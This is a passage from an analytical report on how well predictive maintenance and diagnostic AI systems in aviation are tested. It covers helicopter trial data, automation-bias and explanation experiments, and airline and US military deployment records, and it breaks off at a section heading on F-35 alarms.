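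Even a correct alert might have come too late. The manufacturer estimated that the crack was a tenth of an inch long about six flying hours before the blade failed, and reached its critical length about an hour and a half before the failure. The system could have issued an alert on the flight before the helicopter's last refuelling stop. In the other accident, in 2005, part of the mechanism that controls the angle of a Super Puma's tail-rotor blades broke. The system could have issued an alert after the first flight of the day, but the helicopter took off again 42 minutes later and had to ditch.

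Software that analyses data overnight can't help in such cases, however accurate it is. The CAA concluded that the analysis would have to run on the aircraft, which would display the result after landing. The first person to see the warning might then be a pilot about to take off again, rather than a technician with the fleet's data.

GE Aviation also compared alerts from 20 Super Pumas with 471 records of tail-rotor maintenance. It prepared the data in three ways, each of which produced between 51 and 74 alerts. In each set, about 40% of the alerts came within 10 days of recorded maintenance. Each aircraft had a record about every six weeks, so if maintenance were scattered at random, roughly a fifth of alerts would still match one, about half the observed share.

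The results were more encouraging where the methods agreed. All three detected the same 13 anomalies, and maintenance was recorded within a month of 12 of them, whereas about half would be expected by chance. The alerts therefore seem to be related to the condition of the rotor. But one of the 12 matches was a routine 50-hour inspection, and the engineers found no consistent link between particular faults and vibration patterns, so the system could flag a tail rotor for attention but could not identify which part to replace.

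### Broken gears and simulated engines

In a seeded-fault test on a rig, engineers have little doubt about what is wrong with a part because they damage it deliberately, for example by cutting a notch in a gear tooth. They then run the part under load and record its vibration, stopping at intervals to inspect it so they can compare each reading with the damage at that moment.

Engineers can also let damage develop by itself. Antolick, Branning and Thomas ran two sets of bevel gears on a NASA rig until damage had started and spread on at least two teeth. Two monitoring systems recorded the gears' condition, a third recorded the operating conditions, and photographs showed how the damage grew. The Bristow trials had no comparable record of the damage.

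The CAA's seeded-fault tests on main gearboxes showed that monitoring had to allow for indicators that reacted unexpectedly or fell. A threshold that catches only high readings would miss a fault that lowers them.

Rig tests are limited because engineers choose the damage and the conditions. A crack that starts at a notch may grow differently from one that starts at a hidden flaw, and a gear on a bench has fewer machines vibrating around it. The US Army's minimum of three correct detections for each type of failure is therefore easier to defend when at least some of those detections come from aircraft in service.

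Recorded faults confirmed by inspection are scarce, and an existing monitor has often already found them. Camerini (2018) used flights by an H135 helicopter with small pits on a gear to test a method that learns a boundary around healthy data. An inspection had confirmed the damage, so the label was reliable, but the helicopter's own monitor had detected it first. A test on this fault can show whether a new method detects it with fewer false alarms, but not whether the method finds faults that the existing monitor misses.

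Researchers who want hundreds of failures often simulate them. NASA's turbofan data, a popular benchmark, contains records of simulated engines that wear until they fail. A program trains on complete histories. It then receives others that stop before failure and predicts how many flights each engine has left, a number the researchers already know exactly.

Parts in a real fleet rarely run to failure, because mechanics try to remove them first. If an operator replaces a gearbox at 1,900 hours, the record shows only that it could last at least that long. A researcher who labels the removal as a failure may train the diagnostic program to predict the replacement schedule instead of the wear.

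Labels taken from repair records can also be wrong because the mechanic replaced a healthy part, which matters especially for language models that read technicians' notes. Suppose researchers test a model on 500 old cases and mark its diagnosis correct if it names the part the mechanic replaced. If that part was healthy in 100 of the cases, a model that found the real fault every time would score 80%, while one that repeated every mechanic's mistake and got the other cases right would score 100%.

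A diagnostic system that scores well can also do worse when operating conditions change. Azzam and Harrison tried to predict the vibration of three Super Puma helicopters from how they were flying. A simple model based on air density and blade tip speed produced a correlation of only 0.17 between predicted and measured vibration. With 12 measurements from the flight recorder, the correlation rose to 0.78 for sideways vibration, so flying conditions accounted for about 61% of the variation. A program trained on steady cruising flights could easily mistake a different kind of flying for a fault, or miss a fault hidden by it.

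### One set of results, several accuracies

Azzam and Harrison also taught two programs to diagnose bearing faults from metals in gearbox oil. They had 133 samples from ten gearboxes. Eight came from a case of flaking in the rotor-mast bearing, nine from a case of flaking in another bearing, and the other 116 from healthy bearings. They trained the programs on about half of each group and tested them on the remaining 66 samples. The programs correctly identified all the healthy samples and all those from the second fault, but classified two of the mast-bearing samples as healthy.

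Two errors in 66 samples is an accuracy of 97%. A program that called every sample healthy would detect no faults and still score 88%, so accuracy on these samples does little to distinguish a good program from a bad one.

The published detection rate for the mast bearing is 75%, which is consistent with two misses among all eight samples. But four of those samples were used for training. If one program made both misses on the other four, its detection rate on new samples was 50%.

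For a maintenance manager, though, even 50% might be excellent, because one oil sample from a failing bearing is enough if it triggers a warning early. The programs found both faults, and their correct results would have revealed the mast-bearing fault 170 hours before the magnetic plug did. The plug is a device that collects metal chips from the oil.

These figures don't show how the programs would perform on a different gearbox, because each fault's training and test samples came from the same case. To decide how much authority to give such a program, an operator would need to know how many separate faults it had encountered, how many it had detected early enough for someone to act, and how many alerts it had issued per thousand flying hours.

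The operator would also need to know how often the program had no usable data. In another of Azzam and Harrison's tests, a line engineer was worried about a helicopter that the analysis had not flagged. The program needed readings from four flight conditions, and that helicopter had no complete record. An accuracy figure based only on complete records would exclude such helicopters.

### Faults and people outside the test

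Unlike a program that recognises only the faults it has been taught, a detector trained on healthy machines can flag a fault whose signs nobody predicted. In the Canadian accident, the clearest sign of the cracked blade was vibration at five times the rotor's speed. Engineers could not have predicted this, but a model of normal vibration flagged it.

That advantage disappears if the fault doesn't affect the measurements. GE Aviation also looked at two main-rotor failures, a broken blade and a cracked blade yoke, and found no sign of either in the recorded data. Better software would not have helped, because the sensors had not picked up either fault. A test on known, visible faults can show that a system detects them, but not how many other faults it cannot detect.

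The trials provide even less evidence of how technicians would respond. In 2008, GE Aviation specialists read the results and sent Bristow a daily report on which anomalies to follow up. The trial therefore measured the software together with experts who knew it well. Without them, an ordinary maintenance base would have had to sort through 1,509 alerts itself.

A correct alert doesn't guarantee a correct repair either. In the 1995 Super Puma incident, the third tail-rotor case in the CAA study, the existing monitor issued an alert about five flying hours before a cracked hinge part failed. Staff inspected the tail rotor but didn't find the crack, and rebalancing the rotor stopped the vibration for a time.

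## Experiments and surveys on accepting or rejecting machine advice

Researchers usually study how people respond to a diagnostic system by giving them one with deliberately planted errors. Because the researchers know which outputs are wrong, they can count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Operators can rarely count either in daily work, since a technician who dismisses an alert may never learn whether it was right.

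Many of the participants in these experiments were students. The studies closest to maintenance tested engineering students, factory inspectors and, in one case, three press operators, so their results may not apply to licensed aircraft mechanics.

### Relying on an aid that is usually right

Researchers divide mistakes caused by automation bias into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that an automated aid didn't announce, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on some of the early experiments, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map.

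Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

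The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses in 100 to 88.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where it was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid was therefore a net benefit only if a mistake on one of those 12 events did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. In maintenance, the faults that a monitor misses may be among the most dangerous, so a better overall score isn't enough to justify relying on the monitor.

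Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought the aid was often wrong tended to make fewer. (One passage in the report states this second result the other way round, but the correlations are negative.)

Skitka tested whether a second crew member or a reminder to check would reduce errors, using another 144 students in 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

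Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for those who knew only that they could check, but they made just as many omission errors. Telling students that they must check had no significant effect.

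Training helped only with commission errors, probably because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert. The second crew member's failure suggests that a second signature may not catch a program's mistakes in maintenance either. The pairs were an imperfect model of a double inspection, though, because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, while an independent inspector only checks.

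Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability among pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. When the researchers made some pilots more accountable than others, performance did not differ significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. The study therefore doesn't establish that an airline can produce the same care by making technicians sign for every alert they close.

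The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that they had expected but that hadn't been there. If technicians do the same, their accounts of why they trusted a diagnosis will be unreliable, so maintenance software should record what was on the screen when they decided.

### False alarms do more harm than misses

Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for continuing other work while the aid is silent. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are real, and reliance only on how often silence means all is well. False alarms would then make people slower to act on alerts, and misses would make them watch the equipment more closely, but neither would have both effects.

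*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory on 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report a failure when the gauge went outside a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. Failures occurred on 40 of the 80 trials.

One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid detected all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both flawed aids were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

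The researchers measured how well each group could tell failures from normal readings:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of failures that people reported, F is the share of normal trials on which they wrongly reported a failure, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. The shares in the table follow from how often each group agreed with its aid. The researchers didn't record this for the group without an aid.

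| Aid | Failures reported | Normal trials wrongly reported | d′ | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 96% | 7% | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 30% | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 96% | 18% | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The aid that gave false alarms was worse than no aid. Students who had it took longer to respond even when an alert was real, probably because they were checking the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students with the aid prone to misses performed about as well as those without an aid. When it gave an alert, they responded as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

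The theory correctly predicted the effect of misses but not of false alarms. While their aid was silent, students whose aid gave false alarms also steered worse than those with the perfect aid. They could safely have ignored the gauge during these periods, because their aid never missed a failure. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which participants flew a simulated drone with similarly flawed aids. False alarms drew their gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment had too little data to be conclusive.

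Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. People notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms may damage their general trust in a system more. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms heard 72 alerts, compared with 8 for those whose aid was prone to misses, and the interruptions alone may have made steering harder. They may also have been reading the gauge in advance to judge the next alert quickly.

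For a maintenance base, this means that false alarms waste more than the time spent investigating them, because technicians may also start making unnecessary checks on aircraft with no alert. But the experiment doesn't show that operators should raise their alert thresholds. Students with the aid that gave false alarms still reported 93% of the failures, well above the 57% that justified the sensitive threshold in the earlier example. That rate may not hold in a hangar, because 40 of the experiment's 72 alerts were real, compared with 1 in 106 in the earlier example.

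### Factory inspectors and a change of display

The largest experiment close to maintenance, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), took place at a Siemens electronics factory. The workers of one shift each examined 200 product images for missing, wrong or faulty components. They made 9,600 assessments, which implies 48 workers. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most influenced the score.

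Workers who saw only the score found 82.0% of the defective products, and those who also saw the heatmap found 93.0%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The AI by itself would have found 92.9%. Workers who saw only the score therefore made detection worse by overruling the AI when it was right, a real case of the loss from human review calculated earlier. Heatmaps brought detection back to the AI's own level but no higher. They had a clearer benefit for good products. Workers with heatmaps wrongly rejected about 0.4% of these, while the AI alone would have rejected 1.7% and workers with only the score rejected 4.8%. (These three figures follow from the published detection rates and average accuracies.)

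The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. This time human review improved detection. The AI alone would have found 71.4% of the images with lesions, while radiologists found 90.4% with or without heatmaps. But they also wrongly reported lesions in about 32% of clear images with the score alone and 23% with heatmaps, compared with 7% for the AI.

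Together, the two experiments show why adding a person does not always make a detection system safer. The radiologists were much better than their AI at finding lesions, so their corrections helped. The factory AI was very good at finding defects, and the workers' corrections helped only when the workers could see what it had reacted to.

### Better judgement or more agreement

An explanation can make people agree with a program more often without making them better at recognising its mistakes. To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to count responses to correct and wrong outputs separately. People will accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones if an explanation improves their judgement, but they will accept more of both if it only makes the program more persuasive.

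| Group | Display | Followed correct outputs | Overruled wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists | Score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

By this test, heatmaps improved the factory workers' judgement. Among the radiologists, the heatmaps also raised agreement with the AI when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless count both experiments as successes, because average accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points among the workers and 4.7 among the radiologists.

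Whether the radiologists' trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. If 10% of a program's outputs are wrong and an explanation affects people as it did the radiologists, then in every 1,000 outputs people will wrongly reject 87 fewer correct ones and wrongly accept 7 more bad ones. The explanation then does more harm than good if accepting a bad output costs more than about 13 times as much as rejecting a good one. In the gearbox example, an accident costs 10,000 times as much as an inspection, so an explanation that made technicians slightly more willing to accept a false all-clear would do more harm than good. The radiologists' extra mistaken acceptances did not cause them to miss more lesions, since both groups found the same share.

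A likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the explanation. If a heatmap marked a corner of a circuit board, the worker could compare that corner with a picture of a faultless board, whereas a radiologist has no faultless picture of the same patient. For a gearbox alert, a checkable explanation might show the frequency of the measured vibration peak next to the rate of impacts that a pit in the bearing's outer ring should produce, given the bearing's geometry. If both are 200 per second, the technician has a reason independent of the program to believe the diagnosis.

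Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested explanations on a task much closer to maintenance and found no benefit. They gave 24 chemical engineering students a simulated aid for condition-based maintenance of a hydraulic system. The aid judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. It was right in 40 of 48 cases (83.3%).

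Each student worked with four versions of the display. The basic version showed sensor readings and a table of probabilities. The others added the weight the aid gave each reading, the if-then rules behind its conclusion, or both. None of the additions significantly affected how often the students identified the part's condition, followed the aid correctly or rejected it correctly. Trust, confidence, workload and response time didn't change significantly either.

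The result is only weak evidence against explanations. Each student saw just two wrong outputs with each display, so there was very little data for comparing correct rejections. With the weights, the estimated odds of a correct rejection rose by 43%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% fall to more than a tripling. The students had also learned to work out the answer from the readings and probabilities, which every version showed. An explanation may add little for people who have time to do the whole calculation. These students took an average of four and a half hours over two days, which a line mechanic with an aircraft due out in an hour does not have.

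Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested only three operators, all experienced, from a press line at a car manufacturer. They dealt with four simulated faults using two displays. One showed only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, signs of the system's confidence and recommended repairs. Apak reports steadier trust and better awareness with the fuller display, but gives no statistical test. Because the operators met the same faults with both displays, practice could also explain some of the difference.

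Apak's most useful observation is that even a seemingly correct warning could annoy operators if it interrupted production. They were also sceptical of output that didn't fit the normal working of the line. Time pressure could plausibly have a similar effect in aircraft maintenance, where an alert an hour before departure is much less welcome than the same alert overnight. But none of these three studies varied how much time participants had, so the size of the effect on maintenance decisions remains unclear.

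Process-control researchers face the same shortage of qualified participants. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant where four groups of 23 people handled alarms with different kinds of support, including AI advice for one group. Most were master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, but some staff familiar with the process also took part.

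Even an explanation as short as a confidence score can do harm. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) ran an online experiment in which 28 health professionals diagnosed breast cancer with AI advice. Low confidence scores reduced their trust. High scores greatly increased it, but also led them to rely on the AI too much and made their diagnoses less accurate.

Maintenance software could easily cause the same problem. A technician who reads a "probability of anomaly" of 0.98 from GE Aviation's system as a 98% chance of a damaged gearbox will trust the number far too much. Before displaying such a score, operators should check it against inspection findings and tell technicians what the probability refers to.

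### Six thousand plans in an hour

Military planners may have to choose among many recommendations instead of accepting or rejecting one. The US Air Force's 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments are an example, although they concerned battle management, not supply. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the Air Force said that two AI systems from commercial suppliers produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour.

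That figure measures only how much the software produced, not how many of the solutions were good or whether officers accepted them, changed them or noticed the bad ones. If an officer spent ten seconds on each, reading all 6,000 would take almost 17 hours. In practice, software would have to rank them and show the officer perhaps the top three for each problem. The officer would still approve the plan, but the software would already have ruled out about 297 other solutions to each problem.

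The same would happen with a program that proposed hundreds of ways to share out fuel. A supply officer who sees three plans can compare their routes and delivery times, but won't know that the program discarded a slower plan that kept every unit supplied. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible for battle management, said the next experiment would have machines help show the risks and possible gains and losses of each course of action. That would help the officer choose between the plans on the screen, but it would not reveal the ones the program had discarded.

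To test human reliance on AI, researchers would need plans with known errors. For example, they could give half the officers a plan that sends fuel over a bridge too weak for the trucks, and count how many catch the error with and without the AI's endorsement.

### What people report and what they do

Surveys can show what worries people about AI, but they are a poor guide to how people will treat its advice. EASA surveyed aviation professionals across Europe on the ethics of AI and released the results in August 2025. Airport Industry-News reports that respondents gave eight hypothetical uses an average acceptance score of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint.

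About two-thirds of the respondents had reservations, including outright rejection of one scenario. They were concerned about the limits of AI performance, privacy, accountability, safety and the loss of human skills. A majority wanted strong oversight by EASA and national authorities. These answers help a regulator decide what to address first, but the respondents were judging systems they hadn't used. A mechanic who rates AI inspection a 3 may be following it without checking four months later if it has been right every day.

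In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), maritime professionals assessed an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. They were generally positive about it, and age groups showed no clear difference in openness to the technology. They valued its help with decisions and situational awareness, but worried that it would be unreliable and that crews would depend on it too much and lose expertise.

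Participants' ratings of the assistant's explanations varied more from one scenario to another, while their trust stayed much the same. The trust questions may therefore have measured a general attitude to the assistant more than a judgement about each piece of advice. A technician needs to judge each piece of advice, because the same monitor can be right about a bearing and wrong about a sensor.

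Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, compared trust with performance among 177 specialists. Some used a program to check whether two photographs showed the same person, as at an airport security desk, and others used one that summarised documents for an intelligence report. Each program had a version that revealed a lot about its sources, uncertainty and reasoning, and another that revealed less. The researchers based the fuller version on nine standards that American intelligence agencies use to judge written analysis.

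The specialists generally rated the fuller versions higher on those standards, and people who gave higher ratings also reported more trust. But the researchers concluded that higher ratings may not lead to the person and the program performing better together. If an armed force chose its maintenance software by asking technicians which system they trusted, it might therefore pick the best-presented one.

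Skitka's first experiment found a gap in the other direction, with students underestimating the aid they were given but still following about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Doubting the aid didn't lead them to check the gauges at the right moment, perhaps because the joystick task kept them busy.

People can also be wrong about whether an explanation has helped them. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and Tax in which participants said they understood a program better when they had more information about it, but performed worse with any information than with none. Operators testing a new display should therefore measure how many planted errors technicians catch with it, as well as asking whether they like it.

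Experience doesn't reliably protect people from accepting wrong machine advice. Wrong suggestions reduce the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and experienced pilots can be more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. A senior mechanic knows more about gearboxes than an apprentice, but has also seen the monitor be right many more times and so may trust it more.

*Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance* proposes AXTENI, a framework for decisions that aircraft technicians make with AI, and treats trust as a condition for making those decisions ethically. The experiments suggest that trust plays a smaller role. Airlines need technicians who check the outputs that need checking, and neither high nor low general trust guarantees that.

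### Why rare faults are hard to study

Laboratory researchers make faults common so that they have enough to analyze. Earlier experiments with simulated drones typically included only two or three errors of one kind, too few for firm conclusions, so Dixon and colleagues raised the number to 32. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent, and each session contained a balanced set of clear and uncertain cases. Such designs use laboratory time well, but people behave differently when they expect trouble every minute than when they expect it every two years.

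People can be much better at catching an aid's misses when it misses often, because they have to watch it closely. Students in Dixon's experiment caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed, while those in Skitka's caught 59% of the events that theirs failed to announce. Dixon's aid missed four failures in five and Skitka's missed about one event in 17, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Technicians have far less reason to keep looking for gearbox faults when faults are rare and their monitor misses only one in 20.

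Frequent faults can also make people seem better at responding to alerts than they are, because most of the alerts in Dixon's experiment were real. If only 1 in 106 alerts were real, an experiment with 72 alerts would often include no real ones.

Dixon's students also had feedback that Bristow's staff lacked. A green or red screen after every trial let the students learn within minutes how far to trust their aid, whereas Bristow's staff received no teardown reports during the helicopter trials. Without feedback, a technician can keep the same mistaken opinion of a monitor for years. The students could also check every output against a gauge that was always right, but a technician has no such reference for a bearing inside a closed gearbox.

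A realistic trial would be very large. To estimate the share of real alerts that technicians act on to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 62 real alerts if the true share is about 80%. With one real alert in every 106, that means roughly 6,500 alerts, or a year of alerts for about 126 technicians who each handle one a week. Someone would also have to inspect the aircraft after every dismissed alert to find out which dismissals were mistakes.

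Operators could shorten the trial by adding simulated faults to the normal alerts and stopping the exercise before anyone removed a part. But if one alert in 50 were simulated, technicians would see convincing faults about three times as often as before, and might take alerts more seriously during the trial than after it ended.

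## Maintenance systems in daily use

Airlines and armed forces handle far more real alerts each year than any experiment could stage. Their records could show how often people act on a program's advice and how often the advice is right, but so far they provide better evidence of how often people act on it. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell the software or from the offices that run it.

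In nearly all of these systems a person still decides whether to remove a part or release an aircraft. The software makes smaller decisions that are easy to overlook, such as which aircraft an engineer examines, which alarms a filter hides and which reports a committee reads.

### The life of an airline alert

In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), Sindewald, Latini and Rice of Boeing describe how the company manages a catalogue of thousands of alerts. An alert starts as a request. Engineers check whether an existing alert covers the problem and whether the maintenance manual contains a procedure for technicians to follow. They then describe normal operation, work out how to recognise past failures in the records, and use costs to set the alert's minimum required performance.

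After developing the alert on old data, the engineers run a "beta" test on live flights. Because they already know which parts failed in the old data, they can tune the alert to fit those failures without noticing. The live test helps expose that bias and shows whether the people who will receive the alert can use it.

Once the alert is released to the whole fleet, Boeing allows a "burn-in" period before judging it. At first the engineers only count alerts per flight and compare the rate with what they expected, because airlines may not act on a new alert straight away. Rarer failures need a longer period. If a valve fails once in 20,000 flights, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year will have only five failures a year to learn from.

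As airlines begin to use the alert, their feedback leads to adjustments. Eventually a design change or better monitoring makes it obsolete, and a review board decides whether to retire it. Sindewald and colleagues warn that operators who keep receiving obsolete alerts grow tired of them and stop trusting the other alerts.

One example is a valve on the 737 MAX that controls the flow of air used to cool hot bleed air from the engine. A maintenance light linked to the valve had become one of the main causes of schedule disruption across the worldwide fleet, and the supplier traced most of the failures to a torn seal. Boeing's first alert detected early signs of a tear from full recordings of each flight, but those took a day or two to transmit and process. A second version used data prepared on the aircraft and could warn almost at once.

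The supplier then changed the valve, which made the alerts unnecessary on modified aircraft. Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that report having made the change, a process that has already taken years. If an airline reported the change but still had an old valve in its spares store, and a mechanic later fitted it, the decision to suppress the alerts would mean that nobody received a warning about its seal.

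### Why acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy

Boeing can't easily check every alert against the part that came off the aircraft, because removal and logbook data are often incomplete. Sindewald and colleagues therefore propose judging alerts first by how airlines respond to them. They treat an alert as good if users often accept and complete it, and as poor if users often reject it or let it expire. Engineers look for other explanations, such as missing spare parts, and then study the worst-performing alerts in more detail.

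Ranking alerts by acceptance rate is a practical way to find those that annoy people, but it can place an alert that misses most failures above a more useful one. Suppose that 100 valves fail in a year. Alert A warns about 20 of them and gives no false alarms, so engineers accept all its warnings. Alert B warns about 90 and also gives 30 false alarms, which the engineers reject. Alert A's acceptance rate is 100% and alert B's is only 75%, although B caught 70 more failures. Because only the lowest-ranked alerts get a closer look, A's 80 misses could go unnoticed.

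Engineers' acceptance of alerts also reflects how persuasive the alerts are, as it did among the radiologists who saw heatmaps. If a supplier tunes its alerts to raise acceptance, it may make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

### How operators deal with false alerts

False alerts remain a problem for the industry. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

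Boeing says it has adjusted the logic and frequency of alerts in its Airplane Health Management service to reduce clutter and match customers' preferences. An airline that asks for fewer alerts is in effect choosing what share of faults the system will miss, often without knowing what that share is. This is a commercial matter for a valve that causes delays, but if a part's failure could bring down an aircraft, the airline should see how many past faults the new setting would have missed before agreeing to it.

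Another remedy is to give engineers more context. United Airlines uses Lufthansa Technik's AVIATAR platform, and a United executive told RCR Wireless (2022) that the airline had connected its maintenance logbook, predictive alerts and technical manuals. An engineer who can see that a mechanic changed the sensor yesterday has a good reason to doubt today's alert. United describes the result as "decision support", so its staff decide whether to follow the program's recommendations.

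Lufthansa Technik also sells an AI tool that looks for recurring defects. Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar’s First AI Tool* reported that more than 20 airlines had received it and that the company expected later versions to generate troubleshooting recommendations. Deciding that three differently worded logbook entries describe one recurring fault can determine whether mechanics search for a root cause or replace the same part again.

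Claims about results are harder to judge. Boeing's product page for *Airplane Health Management* advertises 156 consecutive days of perfect technical dispatch reliability, meaning that no technical fault delayed or cancelled a departure. A new or well-maintained fleet might achieve much of that without predictions. Lang (2023), in *AVIATAR*, credits Lufthansa Technik's predictions for bleed-air systems with cost savings and steadier operations. Both companies sell their software, and neither claim includes a comparison with similar aircraft that flew without it.

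*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, repeats an airline's claim that over 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts were valid. That rate would be excellent for the engineers receiving the prompts, but it doesn't measure how many failures occurred without one. "Valid" could also mean anything from a reading outside its limits to a part that a workshop found broken.

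### What auditors found in the US armed forces

The US Defense Department first told its services to pursue predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that they were running pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Six months before that, the DOD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) had warned that the services could miss savings. According to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*, the audit found that they had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system.

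Some of the delay came from mechanics who did not believe the forecasts, and GAO's account of the destroyer USS Mason shows that such doubts can be justified. In the Navy's first demonstration on the ship, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second demonstration, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the prompts more often. Because the Navy made both changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the corrected algorithms and how much from the coaching.

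Other reasons had little to do with accuracy. Overworked mechanics were reluctant to replace something that still worked. Mechanics at one base said that recording predictive work separately took time away from urgent repairs. Successful predictive maintenance could also reduce a unit's staff, because the services base staffing partly on maintenance hours. Mechanics who expected good forecasts to shrink their team therefore had a motive to reject them. When an Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year, mostly by adjusting routine jobs such as oil changes, the Army had to exempt it from personnel cuts.

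A parts shortage can also prevent mechanics from acting on a forecast, even when nobody has questioned it. The Air Force chose certain components of its KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares, but three years later it had run out. If mechanics leave an aging part in place because no replacement is available, the software should not record that as disagreement with the forecast.

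The services reported large savings to GAO. Three of the examples include both money and labour, so it is possible to divide one by the other:

| Aircraft | Reported cost avoided | Maintenance hours saved or moved to other work | Cost avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army CH-47 helicopters | $24 million | 6,237 | About $3,800 |
| Army UH-60 helicopters | $215 million | 5,324 | About $40,400 |
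| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million | 84 | About $14,300 |

A mechanic's hour costs far less than $40,000, so most of the savings must come from something else, such as parts or breakdowns that officials believe they prevented. Any savings attributed to prevented breakdowns depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. GAO notes that the examples come from limited experience and that the services generally lacked measures to evaluate the results.

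A Navy example has a firmer count. Episodes in which F/A-18 and EA-18G crews lacked oxygen, lost cabin pressure or had similar problems rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy says they fell by about 80% after it introduced a monitoring tool in 2019. But it was also making other changes to reduce them in those years, so the tool can't be credited with the whole fall.

The services have made more progress in organising predictive maintenance than in finding out whether it works. By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations. Every service had named an organisation to lead the work, and most had written a plan. Of the eight recommendations on measuring and monitoring results, GAO had closed only the Navy's two. The Army expected to develop its measures in 2027.

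### PANDA, the Air Force's official forecaster

PANDA, the Air Force's machine-learning tool, became the service's system of record for predictive maintenance in 2023, meaning that it is the official source of that data. Its forecasts take precedence when another tool disagrees, and they are a natural starting point for planning. However, this status does not require a mechanic to remove a part or authorize the software to ground an aircraft.

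The Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office runs PANDA, and in April 2023 the service made the office its centre for predictive maintenance. A few months earlier, Air Force officials had told GAO that the office could not increase the supply of spare parts. Even if PANDA predicted a failure correctly, the office therefore had no way to add the replacement part to stock.

The Air Force made PANDA a system of record before deciding how to judge such forecasts. It told GAO it would finish a plan with measurable goals by December 2025, but had sent no update by January 2026. It would be especially useful to know in what share of forecast-based removals workshops found the part worn, and what share of failures PANDA forecast in time. Without these figures, PANDA's system-of-record status is evidence of the Air Force's confidence in it, but little evidence of its accuracy.

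### The F-35's alarms

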